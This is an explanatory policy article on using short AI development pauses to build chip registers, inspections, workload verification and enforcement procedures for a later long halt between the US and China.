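# Short AI pauses as a way to build verification and enforcement for a longer halt

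## What is the argument for a short first pause?

A short pause is an agreed stop to the development of more capable frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date). It lasts from a few weeks to about a year and has a fixed end or review date. The best-known request for such a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI.

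Most supporters of an AI pause want to give safety researchers or regulators time to catch up with the technology. Some value a short pause mainly because it could help governments enforce a much longer one later. Two governments that paused for six months and checked on each other meanwhile might finish with a register of AI chips, a staff of trained inspectors and some experience of each other keeping a promise.

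### Training and chips

A developer creates a frontier model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work together for months to set the model's internal parameters. Inference is the running of the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both training and inference require compute, which means chips, data centres and power.

The number of chips used to train a leading AI model has grown quickly. In April 2023, the Future of Life Institute's policy brief *Policymaking in the Pause* estimated that a model like GPT-4 needed thousands of chips running for months. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine Nautilus in autumn 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips running for four to six months at a single site in Texas.

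Hardware on that scale is hard to hide, which is why most plans for a pause begin with chips. The Future of Life Institute's brief argued that governments can monitor compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because they can measure it and few companies supply it. Fithian pointed out that one Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips, and one German company makes the mirrors inside them. Buyers also leave records, since a business that spends $10 million on computers will want the tax deduction. Someone still has to compile those records into a register, and Fithian says a halt would require, among other things, finding the vast majority of existing chips.

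### Pause, slowdown and long halt

In a slowdown, development continues at a lower rate. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) so that work on preventing risks could keep up with capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Delaying a release differs from both a slowdown and a pause because the developer keeps building, so capabilities grow as fast as before. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likewise separates limits on what developers may use, such as compute or automated research, from rules that make them hold finished models back for testing.

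A long halt is an agreed stop that lasts several years or until the parties meet stated safety conditions. Fithian and Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher, are among more than two dozen researchers who proposed a halt of about ten years in October 2026. Under their proposal, chipmakers would switch to chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. The Future of Life Institute's September 2025 Statement on Superintelligence set conditions instead of a date. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely.

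A halt becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog essay on a 2023 debate about pausing, explains that researchers find more efficient ways to train models and chipmakers produce better chips, so a given model requires less and less hardware. A ban that at first covers a few giant data centres must eventually cover much smaller machines. This effect is minor over six months but could undo the agreement over ten years, unless governments also restrict chip production or research.

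### Verification and enforcement

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, for example by sending an inspector to count the chips in a data centre. Enforcement is what governments do to prevent, stop or punish a violation once they suspect or find one, such as cutting off the data centre's supply of new chips. A long halt needs both, because detecting cheating does little good if a government can't respond to it.

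Three kinds of verification come up repeatedly in proposals for a pause:

- Compute tracking means keeping a checked record of how many AI chips exist, where they are and who controls them.
- Workload verification means checking what declared chips are doing, above all whether they train new models or only run existing ones.
- Whole-lab inspection means giving outside inspectors broad physical access to an AI company, along with read-only access to its computer systems.

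Verification matters because a lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat, even though everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described this problem in July 2026. Fithian and Holliday's plan assumes no goodwill between Washington and Beijing. Each government wants to pause only if it can confirm that the other has paused, so neither can make the deal without a way to prove its own compliance. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) divides verification methods into unilateral ones, which need no permission, and bilateral ones, which need the other side's consent. An agreed pause, even a brief one, would be an occasion for both governments to give that consent.

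### The six steps

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The world may later need a long halt. The remaining steps take this as a premise, and no later section tests it. Even Amodei accepts it in conditional form: he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that anyone could build AI safely.
2. Governments could not enforce a long halt with today's tools. See *What would a long halt need in order to be enforced?*
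3. They could keep a short pause with weak tools. See *Why might a short pause hold when a long one would not?*
4. Keeping it would build tools, institutions and trust that would otherwise come later or not at all. See *Which of these tools need a pause to be built?* and *Does keeping a short pause create trust between rivals?*
5. These would survive the end of the pause. See *What did short nuclear freezes leave behind?* and *What did the AI pauses of 2026 leave behind?*
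6. With them in place, governments would be more likely to agree on a long halt and to keep it. See *Does a first pause make a second one easier to obtain?* and *Can a successful short pause breed complacency?*

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop all training runs above a certain size for six months. Each has to give the other a list of its large data centres and let inspectors visit some of them. In the third month, an inspector reports that one site is using more power than its declared work should need. Officials on both sides have to settle who may ask questions, how quickly they must be answered and what happens if the answers are unsatisfactory. Training resumes after six months, but the lists, the inspectors and the procedure for disputes remain. If a serious accident three years later persuades both governments to stop for a decade, they can start from a system that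 has already worked once.

The claim that weak tools are enough for a short pause depends on how much a cheat could gain. A breakout is a secret advance by one party while the others keep the pause. Its danger depends on catch-up time, which is how long that party needs to reach the paused leader's level, and on the response window, which is how long the others have to respond before the breakout becomes decisive. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) asserted, without a calculation, that six months is too short for others to catch up. Fithian's estimate for Astra gives this claim some support, because a secret run of that size, begun on the first day of a six-month pause, would take most or all of the pause to finish. But the margin is thin, because ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American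 ones. If China secretly ignored a pause for a full year, it could erase the American lead.

A little notation shows where the objections to the whole argument apply. Let *n* be the probability that the world comes to need a long halt. Let *p*₁ be the probability that governments then agree on one and keep it, given an earlier short pause, and *p*₀ the same probability without one. If the short pause does not change *n*, it raises the chance of a needed halt succeeding by

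*n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

With invented values of 0.3 for *n*, 0.25 for *p*₁ and 0.15 for *p*₀, the gain is three percentage points. Supporters would have to weigh that against the pause's downsides.

If governments can build the same tools while development continues, *p*₀ rises towards *p*₁ and the gain shrinks, however useful the tools are. A short pause could also lower *p*₁, perhaps below *p*₀. It could be discredited if people came to believe that it was needless or achieved nothing. If it went well, it could lead to complacency, with people believing that the danger is handled or that stopping again will be easy. So supporters have to show that a pause would produce useful tools that would not have appeared in time anyway, and that its political after-effects would not cancel the gain.

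### How this differs from buying time

The more familiar argument for a pause is that it gives safety research time to catch up, especially alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause" that would come just before developers build dangerous AI, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. Someone who wants a pause to build verification and enforcement should instead prefer an early one, since inspectors and registers take time to set up and must exist before the long halt begins.

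The tests of success also differ. A six-month pause might be far too short to produce any important alignment result but still leave behind a working chip register. Conversely, a company might stop for a year and make real progress on safety, but if no outsider checked anything, its pause would contribute almost nothing to enforcing a later halt.

Some objections raised in the 2023 debate over a six-month pause also apply to a pause meant to build verification and enforcement. Many participants expected AI companies to spend more than six months preparing their next large training run anyway, in which case a pause would not delay anything. Inspectors could still practise counting chips in that time, but if keeping the agreement requires no sacrifice, rivals learn little about whether they would keep one that did. Another worry was compute overhang, in which chips keep improving during the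 pause and developers jump ahead when it ends instead of advancing gradually. Changing the purpose of the pause does not reduce this problem or the risk that a country outside the agreement uses the time to catch up.

The proposal in that debate most like the tool-building case came from David Manheim, who also wanted a pause to produce an institution. He proposed stopping only until governments had set up an agency to monitor frontier models. But that agency would oversee continued development, and his pause would end only when the agency was ready, whereas a short pause ends on a set date whether or not the work is finished.

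### The 2023 open letter

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols. In parallel, developers were to help policymakers speed up work on AI governance. This would include new regulatory authorities, an auditing system, rules on liability, and "oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and large pools of computational capability".

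The letter therefore paired a short pause with building tools such as compute tracking. The institute did not expect the tools to be ready in time. In its FAQs, published nine days later, it wrote that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that a pause could help channel political will towards it. This claim is weaker than the one in step 4, because the pause only has to get the work started.

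Nor was a longer halt the stated aim. The institute's central hope was that competing companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. Its historical precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, at which scientists who had halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA drew up rules for resuming them, and the lesson it took was that stepping back can build trust and afterwards speed progress up. The further idea, that a first pause prepares the way for a longer one, belongs to other writers, among them Katja Grace, whose statement of it comes up in *Does a first pause make a second one easier to obtain?*

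By April the institute was already recommending some of the same tools, whether or not the labs paused. In its policy brief it urged governments to monitor compute use at data centres, make sellers of large amounts of compute check who their customers are, and require chip firmware that can alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.

The Guardian (2023) reported in September that the letter, which by then had more than 30,000 signatures, had failed to secure a pause. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, said he had not expected it to, and blamed a "race to the bottom" among the companies. Support for the specific request was also weaker than the signatures suggested. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter.

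The idea returned in 2026. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies backed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition for an international framework. Some companies also held back their own training without any agreement between governments.

### Where things stand in early December 2026

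As of 2 December 2026, no government is known to have agreed to pause frontier AI development, alone or with another. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). According to the Chinese account of the talks, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. In Washington, lawmakers are negotiating a defence bill that could require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, according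 to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. On 30 November, Amodei asked for the US government to have the power to halt frontier development temporarily.

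## What would a long halt need in order to be enforced?

Governments enforcing a long halt would need to know where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for. These governments would also have to stop researchers from finding ways to train powerful AI on less hardware, and agree in advance on how to respond to cheating.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty that covers all of this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement has no end date and might last for decades. They concede that the political will for it does not exist and call their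 numbers best guesses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), known for its image of a "pause button", also relies on control of compute.

### The limits inspectors would check

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. It sets these limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. This covers models that developers built before the agreement.
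- Anyone planning a permitted run above 10²² FLOP must report it first and give inspectors access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report or approval.

The top limit is deliberately low, to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

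A second rule requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to sit in a facility that its government has declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the rule by accident. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

### A register of chips

Each government would first order owners to report every cluster above the limit. It would then compare those reports with several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. If a firm bought 5,000 chips and declared 3,000, officials would look for the other 2,000.

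Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would submit a register giving the location, type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to each other. It would update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction, so an owner could not report working chips as broken and keep using them.

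New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to the data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other. Selling chipmaking equipment would require American and Chinese consent, because a country could build factories while it was a member and then leave.

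Existing chips are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A government could also falsify its own count. Data centres held about 20 million AI chips in July 2026, according to figures from the research firm Epoch AI, reported in the New York Times and quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). Epoch expects the number to double roughly every nine months, which would bring it to about 200 million by the end of 2028.

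The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a rival scheme, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Plan A would slow AI development through a deal between the United States and China, and later hold AI at the level of top human experts for about ten years. It needs similar tools, including chip tracking and an international registry. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text, the group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

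The missing 1.5% would be 300,000 chips out of 20 million, roughly three times Fithian's minimum for training GPT-6 Astra. Out of 200 million, it would be three million. No single country would hold all the missing chips, and an owner trying to hide them would probably have to scatter them. Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project calculation that a country hiding 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, a register this complete would be enough for a ten-year halt but perhaps not for one lasting several decades.

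Some of the necessary paperwork already exists. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes American rules from January 2026 that require chipmakers to verify who their customers and their customers' customers are, and to send chips to an outside laboratory that confirms their performance. But these rules are part of a policy on selling certain chips to China, a much narrower purpose than counting every chip in the world.

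### Chip location checks

A chip register is useful only if the chips stay where it lists them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses two ways to check. One is for inspectors to visit data centres, which could begin immediately but requires access. The other is to check each chip's location remotely. Typically, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the delay before the reply arrives sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

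Today's AI chips have security features that a firmware update might turn into a tracker, but an owner can decline the update, and a determined government could probably break the security features. Scher and colleagues therefore treat firmware tracking as a supplement that works mainly against companies and individuals.

For stronger protection, Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They estimated that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could resist a capable state that wants to cheat but fears getting caught. Weaker controls might take only months. As of November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that estimate, so they did not shorten it. They add one to two years for fitting the controls to existing chips, assuming governments already know where the chips are, for a total of three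 to seven years.

The US government has considered location tracking to stop chip smuggling. In July 2025 the White House proposed exploring a requirement that exporters of advanced AI chips use location-tracking features, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement* (2025). The following month, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said he had not "personally" discussed the technology with Nvidia or AMD, The Spokesman-Review reported. If the defence bill now under negotiation tightens tracking of exported chips, it will help find American chips in China but will not show China where the chips inside the United States are.

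### Declaring and inspecting data centres

Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Satellites can see the transmission lines and substations that supply it, and thermal cameras can detect its waste heat. A government might hide chips inside a plant that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter. Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors into such plants to look for server racks.

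These methods become less reliable as clusters get smaller. Intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s, but the authors are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, so officials looking for small clusters would depend on sales records, interviews and informants.

The authors would start with the largest sites, because those could break the training limit fastest.

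| Computing power of cluster, in H100s | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When governments would have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The schedule gives most owners too little time to finish a banned run before officials reach them. But it is hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, because the smallest clusters might take two years.

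A member that suspects an undeclared site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

The coalition's Executive Council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. This is a serious weakness because its first two members are the United States and China, and either could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected country no right of refusal. However, no government has ever used that convention's challenge procedure.

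### Workload verification

After finding a data centre, inspectors have to check how its owner is using the chips. Under the draft agreement, the operator declares what the chips are doing, and inspectors compare the declaration with external measurements such as power use, heat and network traffic. Tamper-proof cameras monitor the hardware. The coalition's technical staff can also rerun some of the declared work to see whether they get the same results.

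Another method is to make forbidden work impractical. With 2025 algorithms, chips had to exchange far more data during training than during inference. Connecting them with slow cables would therefore make it very hard to train a large model, but existing models could still answer users' questions. Chips built only for inference, discussed in *Why might a short pause hold when a long one would not?*, would restrict training further.

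A cheat could try to develop decentralised training methods that work over slow connections. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and the draft bans research into these methods. Military and intelligence sites are a bigger gap. The draft allows lighter inspections there because governments would otherwise refuse to join, but they are also the most natural places for a government to put a secret project.

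Enforcement may eventually have to cover inference as well as training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. In that case, inspectors would have to find out what a model was being used for, in addition to whether anyone was training it.

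Automated classifiers could scan prompts and outputs for banned research, but users or models might disguise the work. Alternatively, chips could be designed to run only models on an approved list. The closest precedent is copy-protection software for films and music, which Scher notes has a poor record.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines further options, including mutual checks on hardware and code, and a form of confidential computing that outsiders can verify. Confidential computing processes data inside a protected part of the chip, so an inspector might confirm which program is running without seeing the user's data.

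Estimates of how long this would take vary with the task. Plan A's monitoring technology for known data centres would take one to two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten. Its author is not a neutral source, because he has recommended grants to groups building the technology. The estimate is shorter than the two to five years for on-chip controls, partly because Plan A would put auditors on site to check the equipment for tampering. A chip in a hostile country with no auditors to check it must be much harder to break.

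Governments could start a halt before better verification technology is ready. Under the draft agreement, if inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off, and an inspector can confirm fairly easily that it is off. Better technology would let people keep using existing AI services during the halt. That matters for enforcement too, because governments would find it hard to keep the world's AI data centres switched off for ten years.

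### Restricted research

Chip controls would weaken quickly if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today would take one twenty-seventh as much after three years, and getting there would take 16 H100s about four weeks instead of two years. After ten years, it would take a single H100 about five hours. A single advance can also bring a large drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of about seven.

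The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to develop;
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for getting around the FLOP limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The coalition's technical staff would classify this research as "controlled", meaning it could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited", meaning members could not fund, teach, publish or host it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

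This would be the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because developing a better algorithm may take very little hardware. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, and the draft would let anyone own the equivalent of 16 without declaring it. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

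Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at large scale, however, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. Inspectors could catch cheats at that point by checking the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods. This would not help if a cheat also had a large secret data centre, but it would keep new algorithms off most of the world's computing power.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, five of which aim more to prevent violations than to detect them. For companies known to have the relevant skills, he favours automated tools that scan code and alert a human only when something looks wrong. Companies might also register research plans in advance, or host permanent auditors, as American nuclear power plants have done since 1978. Inspectors could test new models for improvements that permitted work does not explain. But a better score would only justify further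 investigation, because nobody can yet reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model's abilities.

A legal ban might stop much frontier research without any of these tools. Scher's informal guess is that criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment would cut such research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative. Even if it is roughly right, it applies better to law-abiding companies and academics than to a secret government programme.

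### Interviews and whistleblowers

Secret projects need staff, some of whom may reveal the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, which is few enough for officials to track. American and Chinese interviewers would question people who used to do restricted research and check where they work now. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent mistreatment, but its presence might discourage honest answers.

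The draft treaty protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith. It cancels non-disclosure agreements that would prevent a report, bans retaliation, and offers asylum to the whistleblower and their family. It does not include cash rewards, which a government might see as paying its citizens to betray it. Scher is more favourable to rewards and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

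Scher considers interviews and whistleblower programmes straightforward to introduce because governments already know how to run them. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Both would probably become less useful as AI takes over more research, because projects would then have fewer people who could inform on them.

### A standing technical body

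An organization has to employ the inspectors, keep the register and update the rules. The draft gives these jobs to a Coalition Technical Body, with divisions including chip tracking, chip use and research controls. Its director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once. If delay would be dangerous, the director-general could immediately change the FLOP limits, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

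The United States and China would still run their own investigations, and the technical body would have to give both countries all the information it received. That should reassure two governments that distrust international organisations. It also means that each would learn a great deal about the other's AI industry, a problem taken up in *Does keeping a short pause create trust between rivals?*

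The draft leaves much of the detail to later annexes, including the definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring factories. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still recommending that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. It also urged countries with national AI institutes to build technical capacity for verification together. *Which of these tools need a pause to be built?* considers how governments might build this capacity in stages, and whether they could start by inspecting whole AI companies.

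### Agreed responses to a violation

Under the draft, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions.

Five days is too slow to prevent a breach of the training limit, since 10,000 hidden H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day. But the paper sets that limit below the level it treats as dangerous. A run 100 times larger would keep the same chips busy for about four months, so the low limit leaves time for questions, an inspection and some pressure.

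The draft permits cyberattacks on the project, seizure of chips, or military strikes on data centres as a last resort, and calls these "protective actions". The attacker must publicly explain its purpose and say what would make it stop, and other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action. A country may leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment.

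Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself, leaving formal penalties available only against weaker countries. Such penalties can also fail, as when North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. Protective actions do not need the Council's prior approval, so the two strongest members would ultimately restrain each other with the threat of sabotage or attack. It is hard to know whether either would carry out such a threat against a nuclear-armed rival over a suspicious data centre.

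A remote off-switch would be a less violent option. Astral Codex Ten explains that Plan A's chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time, with cruder kill switches until the software is ready. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches as a possible addition to their agreement. Such switches would work only on chips the governments had found.

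### Readiness in late 2026

Several of these components need political agreement more than new technology, so nobody has given a lead time for them.

| Component | What exists in late 2026 | Estimated time to usable form | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Company sales records and some US customer checks, but no international register | 10 days for clusters above 1,000 H100s, 100 days above 100, and two years for the rest, if governments prepare beforehand | Scher and colleagues |
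| Remote location checks | Security features that firmware could adapt, with weak protection against states | Months for weak versions; two to five years for strong ones, plus one to two years to fit them to existing chips | Scher and colleagues, partly citing Aarne, Fist and Withers |
| Data-centre inspection | Satellites, power data and ordinary inspection methods, but no agreed access | Immediate once inspectors have access | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
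| Workload verification | On-site observation and early-stage technical methods | One to two years for known data centres with auditors | Astral Codex Ten, describing Plan A |
| Checks on restricted research | Commercial code-review tools that developers could adapt, but no reliable way to find very small clusters | No figure; some methods need significant research first | Scher |
| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Established methods from other fields | No figure; "straightforward to implement" | Scher |
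| Standing technical body | A draft design and proposals to build capacity | No estimate | Scher and colleagues for the design; IFP for the proposals |
| Agreed responses | Sanctions, export controls and military force, but no agreed procedure for using them to enforce an AI halt | No estimate | Scher and colleagues |

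## Which of these tools need a pause to be built?

Governments could build almost all of these tools while companies keep training new models. A pause is most likely to help with the parts that need a rival's consent, such as letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre, though nobody has shown that a pause is the only way to get it.

Katja Grace argued on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet that building the machinery for one pause would make the next one easier. A reader replied that this was "mostly true even if the pause is not enacted". The reader thought good plans for verifying a pause were urgent, but that the best time for the pause itself was probably more than a year away. If so, most of the benefit that supporters credit to the pause comes from preparing for it, and *p*₀ rises as soon as somebody funds that preparation.

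### Building while development continues

The most detailed programme for doing this comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). In August 2026 it made 23 recommendations for managing automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. None of them is for companies to stop training now.

Several recommendations would expand the US government's expertise. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, at least $84 million a year. CAISI could then station staff inside frontier AI companies. Intelligence agencies would learn to find foreign data centres and work out what the chips inside them are doing, without the owners' help. The bureau that runs American export controls would keep a chip registry using sales information from chipmakers.

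For verification technology, IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists called AIVEC. No organisation currently has the job of making sure these tools are ready if governments suddenly need them. AIVEC would set targets, award grants and persuade companies to donate hardware. Donations would help because a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions. AIVEC would also coordinate a pilot data centre whose owner could prove to outsiders what the chips were running.

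AIVEC would rehearse an international agreement. Teams from AI companies or national AI institutes would each receive a small cluster, drawing less than a megawatt, and run real AI work on it. They would make mock agreements about how they could use their chips, then monitor each other. Prizes would go both to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught and to teams that proved another team had broken one.

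IFP recommends that the US and China hold talks to draft shared guidelines on automated research. The two governments would also discuss which verification technologies they might use and whether they or a third party should do the auditing. IFP wants other countries to help because American and Chinese developers both use a lot of compute in third countries.

Seven of the 23 recommendations aim to extend the American lead over China, partly through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time and a stronger negotiating position. Extending the lead this way might also make China less willing to cooperate on a chip registry, which it could see as a tool for enforcing those controls.

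IFP wants better tools partly to make a pause unnecessary. It expects that, with today's technology, a reliable international agreement would require intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. Better tools would let governments restrict the most dangerous work and leave the rest alone. IFP warns that without them, "pacing" AI development "could become a euphemism for pausing it".

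Work on some of these tools has already begun without a pause. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices called network taps copy the traffic between machines so that a checker can later rerun some of the work and compare the results. The startup Lucid Computing operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

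Amodo has an interest in promoting this work because it builds the equipment. But it also admits that engineers cannot do the work alone, because they need companies and governments to say which claims they most want to verify. For example, they might want to verify that a group of chips is only running inference, that a company is using a particular model that has passed safety tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and uses agreed data. Equipment for checking one of these claims may be useless for checking another. Negotiating a pause would force governments to choose, but IFP's consortium or a serious diplomatic dialogue could do the same.

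Governments could build these tools without a pause, but they may not. Amodo traces the field to a paper published a month before GPT-3 came out in 2020. Six years later, according to IFP, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even by some optimistic measures. That is a poor record for building tools while development continues. But the field mainly lacks money, staff and access to hardware, all of which a modest budget could supply without stopping any training runs.

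### Whole-lab inspection

Whole-lab inspection would avoid most of the technical work by relying on people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. These inspectors would work beside the staff in offices and data centres, examine the hardware and question employees. They would also have read-only access to:

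- company communications and work logs;
- code repositories;
- records of how the company uses its compute.

Read-only access would let inspectors see everything without being able to change it. AI Frontiers says this might be quick to set up because AI companies already monitor themselves closely. Most record their employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of experiments and computing jobs. Inspectors could use AI systems to search this material and flag suspicious items for a human to review.

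With this access, inspectors could check rules much more detailed than a ban on large training runs. To stop AI systems from designing their own successors, inspectors would check whether the jobs using the most compute were research into new capabilities. They could check compliance with limits on how long AI agents work without supervision and how much compute a company uses to run models internally. They could also check that no AI system starts a training run or approves a release by itself.

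Another set of rules would cover post-training, the training that a developer gives a model after the first and usually largest run. Inspectors would measure how much more capable the model had become and look at the training data to see which skills the developer meant to improve. A government might allow training in medicine or resistance to misuse but forbid training that makes a model better at AI research. Inspectors could also confirm that engineers had converted a data centre to inference only, or that its emergency off-switch worked.

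AI Frontiers claims that joint inspection "could be sufficient for many years of delay", during which the two governments could develop better technology, but it offers no calculation to support this. If the claim is correct, it weakens part of the case for a short pause, because governments could begin a long slowdown with human inspectors, without a trial period to invent anything first. They might still want a trial period to test the claim.

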